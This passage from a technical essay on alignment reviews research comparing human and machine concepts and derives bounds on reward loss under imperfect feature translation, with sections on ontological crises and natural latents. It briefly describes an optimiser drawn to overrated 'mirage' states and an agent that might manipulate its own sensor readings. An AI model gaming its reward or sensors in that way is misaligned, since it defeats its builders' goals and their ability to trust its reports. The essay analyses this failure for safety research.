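Brain scans suggest that people's concepts also have a lot in common. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* (2022) describes a classifier trained to identify 28 concepts from the brain activity of all but one of a group of English speakers, then tested on the remaining person. Its average rank accuracy was 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5, and ranged by concept from 0.58 for "equality" to 0.94 for "subtraction". The two studies are compatible, because telling "subtraction" from "gossip" takes much less agreement than deciding whether a finch is more like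 a whale or a penguin.

These differences create a problem for the theorems in which the human's features are a single list, φ_H. If one person trains a robot, φ_H can be that person's list. But reward models usually learn from many people, and the average of those people's features may be a feature that none of them has. Suppose half of the raters judge grace by how an animal swims, and give a seal 1 and a horse 0. The other half judge it by how an animal runs, and give a seal 0 and a horse 1. The average is 0.5 for both animals, so no translation map can recover either group's feature from it.

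### Which image is the odd one out?

Researchers who compare people with vision models often show them three images and ask which is least like the other two. A network can do this without special training. For each pair of images, the researchers multiply the network's matching activations and add up the products. The pair with the highest total counts as the most similar, and the remaining image is the odd one out. If the totals are 8 for a lizard and a fern, 5 for a lizard and a dog, and 2 for a dog and a fern, the odd one out is the dog, whereas most people would probably pick the fern.

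In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for the properties behind such choices. They used 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects and 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, on photographs of the same objects. They then fitted a short list of dimensions to predict each set of choices, with 68 dimensions for the humans and 70 for the network.

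Two experts then judged whether each dimension was mainly semantic, such as "food-related", mainly visual, such as "round", or a mixture. Most human dimensions were semantic, while most of the network's were visual or mixed. Other networks showed the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions. Object similarities for people and for VGG-16 correlated at 0.55.

The network's dimensions looked easy to interpret by the usual checks. Heatmaps highlighted sensible parts of the photographs, and images generated to maximise a dimension fitted the name people had given it. One dimension seemed to represent animals, but when Mahner and colleagues compared it with its closest human counterpart, they found that it was very low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh. Someone who named the dimension after its strongest examples would not have noticed this. A verified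 rule about "animals" that used this dimension would also have applied to empty cages.

### Training models on human judgements

Training can remove some of this mismatch. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear map (plus constants) to the representations of SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, to bring its odd-one-out choices closer to people's. On the 1,854 objects, this raised its agreement with people from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, close to the limit of 66.7 percent set by people's disagreements with one another. The adjusted SigLIP then judged a large number of new image triplets, and the researchers fine-tuned other models to reproduce its judgements.

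To test the results, they collected new judgements from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. *Coarse* triplets show three different categories, *fine* triplets show three images from one category, and *boundary* triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Most models scored 70 to 94 percent on boundary triplets even before the extra training. The table shows how often models agreed with the majority of people on the other two kinds, where guessing would score 33 percent.

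| Model | Coarse: original | Coarse: linear map | Coarse: fine-tuned | Fine: original | Fine: linear map | Fine: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.9 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 62.2 |
| ViT-L, a plain image classifier | 35.5 | 41.8 | 68.6 | 40.8 | 39.3 | 59.5 |

The linear-map columns are the most useful for guarantees that need only a linear translation. On coarse triplets, SigLIP does almost as well with the map as with fine-tuning, so it already contained most of what it needed to match people's choices. The map hardly helps the plain classifier, but another linear map might still work, because the researchers penalised maps that changed the model's similarities between neighbouring images too much. On fine triplets, the map made two of these three models slightly worse.

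Human judgements account for only part of the improvement from fine-tuning. When the plain classifier learned from the original SigLIP, without the map fitted to people's choices, its coarse score still rose to 57.8 percent. Human judgements account for the remaining gain of about 11 points, and for most of the gain with the smaller SigLIP.

On coarse triplets, the fine-tuned models also scored higher than a single person, who agreed with the majority of the others only 61.9 percent of the time. The comparison favours the models, because a model that always picked the most popular answer would score 100 percent however divided people were. As with the seal and the horse, the majority view may not be the view of any one person. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that copying human judgements also copies human errors.

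But the fine-tuned models did reflect some of people's uncertainty. On coarse triplets, these models' uncertainty correlated at about 0.5 with how long people took to answer, compared with below 0.2 for all the original models.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also asked two of Google's multimodal language models the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority on 61.3 percent of coarse triplets, 61.3 percent of fine ones and 89.9 percent of boundary ones. On coarse and boundary triplets, it agreed about as often as a single person does. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0, 58.8 and 89.2 percent. These scores come from the models' written answers, so they don't show how the models represented the images. Both models are older than the ones in use now, and VGG-16 is much older than either.

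### Categories in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human ratings from three classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. A robin, for example, is rated a very typical bird. The comparison covered more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It required access to the models' internal representations, which ruled out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

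Shani and colleagues first used an algorithm to group the items by the models' representations, then compared the groups with the human categories. Their measure is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they match only by chance. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an early model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and older methods that give each word a single fixed list of numbers also did about as well as modern models. So rough human categories seem fairly easy to learn from text.

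The models agreed less with people about how typical an item is of its category. The researchers measured how similar each item's representation is to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated the results with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most text-generating models. It was weaker still in the layers that separated the categories best.

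This is weaker evidence of missing concepts than it may seem, because Shani and colleagues compared the raw representations. The smaller SigLIP's raw similarities also matched human judgments poorly, but a linear map raised its coarse score by 21 points without changing the model. A language model could likewise represent typicality in a few directions that have little effect on the overall similarity between two words. But raw similarity, which Mangal and colleagues use to measure concepts in CLIP, will probably miss such distinctions.

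Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two quantities, where a lower total is better:

- The number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. With eight items in two categories of four, learning the category halves the possibilities, which is 1 bit.
- The average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its category.

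The models' groups always scored better than the human categories. However, the algorithm that formed the groups works by making the distances behind these scores small, so its groups had an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

### Comparing a model's mistakes with a human hierarchy

People also organise concepts into levels of generality, such as oak, tree and plant. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing whether a model has learned such a hierarchy by looking at what it confuses. The method assumes that a model confuses things it treats as similar.

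The method takes the probabilities that a model gives to specific classes and adds them up at each higher level of a human hierarchy. It then calculates how much of the model's uncertainty disappears. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the options. Suppose an image classifier splits its probability 60/20/20 between three classes, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. The result depends on which classes they are:

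| Classes with 60, 20 and 20 percent | One level up | Entropy one level up | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, willow | Trees 100 percent | 0 | 1.37 bits |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 60, aquatic mammals 40 | 0.97 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Elephant, mushroom, bus | Three unrelated groups | 1.37 bits | 0 |

The model recognises the trees as trees but does not identify their species. Its confusion over the elephant makes no sense in human terms, though the model may be responding to something the three images share, such as a grey colour.

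In one case study, Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. The dataset's own hierarchy sorts the classes into groups of five. The classifier was right 67.7 percent of the time. Its confidence was concentrated on one class or one higher-level group in nearly half of all its decisions, but in only 18 percent of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, its confidence was spread over at least four unrelated concepts. Its uncertainty fit the hierarchy better for images of people. When it was uncertain whether an image showed a baby, a boy, a girl, a man or a woman, 74 percent of the uncertainty disappeared at the level of "people".

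A mismatch can also come from a flaw in the hierarchy. CIFAR-100 requires exactly five classes in each group, so it divides vehicles into two arbitrary groups, and the classifier confused vehicles in one group with vehicles in the other. The hierarchy also separates sharks from whales because of biological differences that are hard to see in a 32-by-32-pixel image. When four medical coding experts used the method to examine a set of hospital records, they found problems in the official hierarchy of diseases, and the World Health Organization has since fixed some of those problems.

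The method needs only a model's outputs, so it works even when nobody can inspect the activations. But it doesn't show why a model groups things together. A classifier that recognised people by their clothes would also confuse men with women more often than with trees, and would get a good score for "people". The method also has little to compare when a model is very accurate, because the model makes few confusions.

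### Teaching people a machine's concepts

So far, the aim has been to find human concepts in models. People could also learn the models' concepts. Chess is a good place to try this because computers play it better than any human, and game results show whether a concept is useful.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

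When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones. They searched for a direction v in the network that satisfies

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ those along a worse one. A direction like this represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. With the inequality reversed, it represents something the plan avoids. Among the possible directions, they chose one with the smallest total size of entries, so that most entries are zero.

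They then filtered the directions in two ways. A concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It also had to be teachable, which they tested by checking whether another AI system more quickly learned to play certain positions after seeing examples of the concept.

In one example, White is attacking the black king, and most players would continue by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues can describe the concept behind this plan only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they warn that any label would oversimplify it.

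Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrate the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. They found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the first ones. This shows that people can learn at least some concepts from a network trained without human games. But the filter had already removed concepts that were hard to teach, and these were four of the best chess players in the world. Finding the same moves also doesn't prove that a grandmaster's new concept is the same as AlphaZero's, since different concepts can recommend the same move.

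The grandmasters could learn from examples alone, but Schut and colleagues expect that other fields may need new language. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for precise human concepts that people want to teach machines. A good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. In their first tests, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

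People already have the concepts of length and variety, so these tests show that a new word can give people control over a model, but not that it can teach them an unfamiliar concept. As with "gavagai", a person and a model could also learn a new word from the same examples and still associate it with different concepts.

### Does learning a language supply human concepts?

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems have to share concepts before they can share values. They compare the problem to a conversation between a follower of Aristotle and a follower of Newton. Both use the word "motion", but Aristotle's meaning includes changes of quality, while Newton's is about how objects move through space. They could not settle a disagreement about motion, or easily agree on which questions are worth studying, until they noticed that they meant different things.

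Rane and colleagues think language is necessary but not sufficient for sharing concepts. A person's concept of an apple comes from seeing, holding and eating apples as well as from the word. They therefore recommend training models on images, sounds and physical experience too. They also point out that people keep adjusting their concepts to one another during a conversation. Training on human feedback rewards a model's behaviour, and nobody knows whether it leads the model to form human-like concepts.

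The opposing view is that a language model gets its concepts from people anyway, because it learns from an enormous number of sentences in which people used those concepts and could hardly predict the sentences without them. The evidence partly supports this. Even very simple methods learn the main human categories from text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the odd one out about as well as a typical person on most kinds of triplet. AlphaZero's case suggests that some human concepts are so useful that a system will learn them even without human data.

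People who share a language don't always share concepts. The participants in the study by Marti and colleagues all used the words "finch" and "seal", but often had measurably different concepts of these animals. A model that learns from many people's sentences may therefore learn a mixture of their concepts, or several versions at once, and the word alone doesn't determine which version the model will use.

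Rane and colleagues propose that an AI system should share concepts with people at least as well as people share them with each other. This standard doesn't require perfect agreement, since two people can talk about apples even if one imagines a sweet red apple and the other a sour green one. It seems reasonable for conversation, where someone who notices a misunderstanding can ask what the other person meant. But it is too low for most alignment guarantees, because a proof that assumes identical features doesn't allow for even the differences between two people.

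## What carries over when features match only in part

If even two people differ in their features, a useful guarantee for a machine has to tolerate some error in translating between the machine's features and ours. How much error it can tolerate depends on whether the error is small in every state or only on average.

### A small error in every state

Let φ_H(s) be the human's features in state s and φ_M(s) the model's. The theorem by Lang and Forré needs a matrix T that turns the model's features into the human's exactly. Suppose instead that the translation is slightly off:

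φ_H(s) = Tφ_M(s) + e(s), where the error e(s) has a length of at most η in every state

The human's reward is R(s) = w·φ_H(s), and the model maximises the translated reward R̂(s) = w·Tφ_M(s). These differ by w·e(s), which is never larger than ‖w‖η. Over a whole run the discounted differences add up to at most

B = ‖w‖η × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ‖w‖η / (1 − γ)

Write V for a policy's value under the human's reward and V̂ for its value under the translated one. Then

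V(best policy) ≤ V̂(best policy) + B ≤ V̂(model's policy) + B ≤ V(model's policy) + 2B

The middle step holds because the model's policy is optimal under the translated reward. Each of the other two steps switches from one reward to the other, which changes a policy's value by at most B. So under the human's own reward, the model's policy loses at most 2‖w‖η/(1 − γ) in value.

With ‖w‖ = 1, η = 0.05 and γ = 0.95, the loss is at most 0.1/0.05 = 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 20, so the model loses at most a tenth of that. The loss can reach 2. Suppose the model can stay in either of two places, whose true rewards are 0.55 and 0.45 per step, but its translation gives both a reward of 0.50. The model may then pick the worse place and lose 0.1 per step, or 2 in total.

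Often the loss will be smaller. Only the part of the error that points along w matters, so a bad translation of something the person doesn't care about costs nothing. And if the best action in every state beats every other action by more than 2B, the model loses nothing at all, because a single wrong choice would already cost more than the bound allows. (The two-question test on the island can survive a small translation error for the same reason, provided its inequalities hold with enough room to spare.)

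η is hard to establish because it is a claim about every state, and nobody can check every state of a kitchen or a motorway. One could assume that the error changes slowly, by at most L per unit of distance between states. If every state lies within a distance r of a checked state, the error is at most the largest error found in the checks plus Lr. But the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of measurements, and ten values for each of 20 measurements make 10²⁰ states. The assumption about L also fails wherever a small physical change matters a great deal to people, as when a cup moves the last centimetre over the edge of a table.

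### A small average error

Researchers usually report averages: R², correlations, similarity scores. An average gives no comparable protection.

A robot in a desert can stay at any of 1,000 places. One is a mirage, which the translation scores at 1 per step although its true value is 0. The translation scores the rest correctly. They are an oasis worth 0.9 and 998 places with values spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The average error is 1/1,000 = 0.001, fifty times smaller than the 0.05 above, and the R² is about 0.98. Yet the robot walks to the mirage and stays there. It loses 0.9 per step, or 0.9/0.05 = 18 in discounted total, which is all it could have gained. The earlier bound still holds, but the largest error is now 1, so the bound allows a loss of 40, which is more than the robot could lose.

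A tester who draws 100 of these places at random has a 10 percent chance of finding the mirage. The robot finds the mirage every time, because optimisation leads it towards states that the translation overrates.

When the translation is imperfect, having more options makes a robot more likely to choose wrongly. Suppose the robot knows one place worth 0.6, which it scores correctly, and can also reach some unfamiliar places worth 0.5 each. Its scores for the unfamiliar places have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. An unfamiliar place looks better than the known one if its error exceeds 0.1, which has a probability of 2.3 percent. With 10 unfamiliar places, the robot chooses wrongly 21 percent of the time. With 100 it does so 90 percent of the time, and with 1,000 almost always. The translation is equally good in all three cases, so the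 increase comes entirely from the number of places the robot can reach.

An average error can still support a guarantee if there is a limit on how much the robot concentrates on a few states. Let ε be the average error in reward over a set of test states, and suppose the share of (discounted) time the robot spends in any state is at most C times that state's share of the test. The average error along the robot's path is then at most Cε. By the same argument as before, the robot loses at most 2Cε/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy that obeys the same limit.

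In the desert, C = 10 means that no place may take up more than 1 percent of the robot's expected time. The bound is then 2 × 10 × 0.001/0.05 = 0.4. The robot could meet the limit by picking one of the 100 highest-scoring places at random and staying there. It would end up in the mirage one time in a hundred and earn about 15.1 on average, which is less than the 18 available at the oasis but far better than 0.

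This is probably the most useful result an average can give, but it has two weaknesses. The test has to cover the states that the robot can reach, and rare disasters still count in full. If the mirage were worth −100 per step, a 1 percent chance of staying there would lower the average by 20, more than the other 99 places add.

### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

So far we have taken the matrix T as given. But an agent that learns may replace its ontology, and then someone has to find a translation for a goal written in the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new ontology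 may not mention them. In that case the goal no longer refers to anything, and de Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings can avoid the problem, because these stay the same whatever the agent believes. But builders care about the world rather than the readings, and an agent with such a goal may try to manipulate its readings.

The paper's alternative is to look for a map from the new ontology to the old one. Each ontology must be a *finite state model*, which consists of a finite list of hidden states, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The map φ assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and the utility of the new state is the expected old utility under that distribution. A second map goes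 from the old model to the new one.

A computer searches for the pair of maps that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. To score a pair, it translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's direct prediction. It does the same in the opposite direction and for the sensor readings, then adds up the discrepancies, measured by KL divergence.

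The test case is an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best of ten searches matched the ends to the ends and the squares beside them to the squares beside them, and split the new middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The new utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand one step from that end, the same map would give the square beside the end a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, which also seems reasonable as a compromise.

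De Blanc presents this as an ad hoc method, meant to open the discussion, and notes that it is too slow for large ontologies. A deeper difficulty is that the search uses only the structure of the two models, not the utility function. Suppose the old model contains two sealed boxes that look alike and respond alike to every action, and the programmers gave a utility of 1 to the one that holds a passport. A map that swaps the boxes scores exactly as well as one that doesn't. The search also returns a map even when the best one is poor, so its output doesn't show whether a faithful translation exists.

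### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation must exist for *latent variables*, quantities that an agent uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. For someone who can see only how molecules move, temperature is a latent variable. The question matters for alignment because, as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues, the things people value are latent variables in their own models of the world, not low-level states of the universe.

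Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of everything they might observe there, but each may explain it with different latents. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. Two conditions matter:

- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

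A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is approximately natural for two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium. Either portion is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other.

By the theorem, if Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's is natural, then Bob's determines hers. The idea of the proof is that any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent, since nothing else connects them. Alice's latent is shared information, because either X₁ or X₂ is enough to determine it, so Bob's latent must contain it.

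Conversely, without further assumptions about Bob, only natural latents have a guaranteed translation. Alice's latent must also satisfy mediation. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for everything X₁ has to do with X₂, or he could use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

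When the result is applied to alignment, the person takes Alice's place and the AI system takes Bob's. The demanding condition then applies to the human concept. The system only has to make the same predictions as the person about the two parts of the world, using latents that fully explain how those parts are connected. We can know that a translation exists without looking inside the system, though finding it is a separate problem.

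The theorem still gives a bound when the two conditions hold only approximately. Let ε_med be the information about X₂ that X₁ still adds once Bob's latent is known, and ε_red the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains given only one of the two parts. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is then at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Bob's latent is the bias, and Alice's is whether most of the flips in a batch were heads. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so ε_med = 0. The batches usually have the same majority, except when the bias is close to one half, and ε_red comes to 0.058 bits. The bias therefore fixes the majority up to about 0.12 bits. (One batch determines its own majority exactly, so a more careful count gives 0.058.)

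A natural latent guarantees that some function relates Bob's latent to Alice's, but the theorems about linear rewards and belief models need that function to be linear. In the example it isn't, because the majority jumps from tails to heads as the bias passes one half. The uncertainty is also an average over situations. If Bob's latent determined Alice's in 999 situations out of 1,000 and left it as uncertain as a coin toss in the remaining one, which could be the mirage, the average uncertainty would be only 0.001 bits.

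### How often the conditions hold

Exact natural latents almost never exist. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a forum post from June 2026, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each see a copy of one random bit, so that bit is a natural latent. If Bob's copy is replaced with a fresh random bit 1 percent of the time, their observations still share 0.955 bits of information, but there is no longer anything that both can work out with certainty.

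A sequel from July 2026, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, calculates how close one can get when the two observations follow a joint normal distribution. If a latent explains the whole correlation, someone who sees only one observation can't fully determine the latent, and the missing information approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1. The reason is easiest to see when Alice and Bob each watch a long run of rolls of the same die, whose bias is unknown. Bob's rolls would double Alice's data and halve the variance of her estimate, giving her another half a bit of information however many rolls she has already seen.

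I don't think half a bit matters much in itself. The two sides share 2.8 bits at a correlation of 0.99 and more at higher correlations, so the part out of reach becomes a small fraction. Coarse concepts such as "mostly heads" also do much better than the exact bias. But the half bit does mean that noisy observations leave some error that more data of the same kind can't remove.

The premise that both agents make the same predictions is more fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a cable that carries a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output matches the input, so its natural latent is the whole message. The other is almost sure that the output is random noise, so its natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, which makes the KL divergence between their predictions only about 50 bits. Both latents are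 natural to within about a billionth of a bit, but they differ by a million bits.

This may not be a case of near agreement, since the two agents would disagree about the first message they saw. The post acknowledges that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here. As a partial fix, it gives a standard way to construct latents for which some bound holds, though the bound gets worse as the number of observed variables grows. In the discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell's side acknowledges that the main theorem still isn't robust on this point and mentions another version of the theory that is. The same discussion includes a warning that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused.

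The gap matters for alignment because a system worth worrying about will predict some things better than people do. The theorem needs agreement only about two parts of the world, so one could apply it only where people already predict well. But a commenter in that discussion points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't settle, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, since a good enough fake image can fool every camera. Redundancy then fails, so the guarantee no longer holds in the case where people most need a translation.

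### Whether closer representations help in practice

Even without a guarantee, one can ask whether systems that represent the world more as people do behave better. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) begins with a model in which a teacher describes a new object to a student through comparisons such as "it is closer to the cat than to the truck". With probability ε, the student's representation reverses a comparison. The comparisons then act as a channel that flips each bit with probability ε, so each one carries 1 − H(ε) bits, where H is the binary entropy.

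| Share of comparisons that differ | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10 percent | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 30 percent | 0.12 bits | 8.4 |
| 50 percent | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90 percent | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |

A student who knows that nine answers in ten are reversed can reverse them all, which explains the odd-looking result in the last row. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which students with intermediate agreement learn worst.

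To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with more than 425,000 human judgements of similarity. They measured how well each model learned new categories from 1 to 80 examples and how well it classified unusual images. The table gives the average percentage of unusual images classified correctly by the five models that best matched the human judgements, the five nearest the average match, and the five that matched least.

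| Images | Closest to people | Average | Furthest from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most classifiers | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

Learning from few examples followed the same pattern. Across all the models, alignment measured on similar images predicted about 20 percent of the variance in learning from a single example per category. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the images people had judged.

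I find the benefit of high alignment more convincing than the explanation of the U. In the theory, the upturn comes from students who reverse more than half of the teacher's comparisons. But even a representation unrelated to people's would agree with about half of their comparisons, and the models with "low" alignment were low only relative to the other models. Something else, such as architecture, may explain their success, since all the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples. Whatever the cause, a developer who makes a poorly aligned model slightly more human-like can't assume that it will improve.

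Values are closer to the subject of the guarantees. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected ratings of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee, on ten scales that included morality, honesty and fairness. A simple learning agent chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds and received a noisy version of the human rating each time. It then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The agent's only representation of the actions was a fixed table of how similar they are, taken from one of 20 language models. These tables agreed only modestly with human judgements of similarity, with the highest correlation being 0.40, for GPT-4.

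Agents with more human-like tables generally chose better among the new actions. For morality, the correlation between a table's agreement with people and the agent's average score was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues counted only similarities between an old action and a new one, which an agent needs to generalise. The overall correlations for fairness and honesty were 0.35 and 0.41. For difficulty, more human-like tables brought no benefit on new actions, perhaps because what is difficult varies so much from person to person.

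The effect on safety during learning was less consistent. On four of the ten scales, including morality, agents with more human-like tables took *more* actions rated below 50 while they learned. Wynn and colleagues found that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that severely bad actions became rarer.

A control experiment shows that whether human similarity is the better representation depends on the task. When the reward was the number of characters in an action's description, a table based on length scored 80 points during learning and the human table scored 70. For morality, the human table scored 80 and the length table 44, and agents took 38 bad actions with the human table and 594 with the length table. In simulations where the researchers gradually corrupted a perfect table, agents past some point did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity.

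These results are correlations over a short list of actions that people had already rated. None of the agents could search for an action that its table overrated, as the robot in the desert does, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a strong optimiser would behave. The link was also much weaker when language models chose the actions themselves. Across nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, the correlation between human-like similarity judgements and average score was only 0.1. Most took fewer than one immoral action on average, which left little room for improvement, and all of them are much older than the models in use now.
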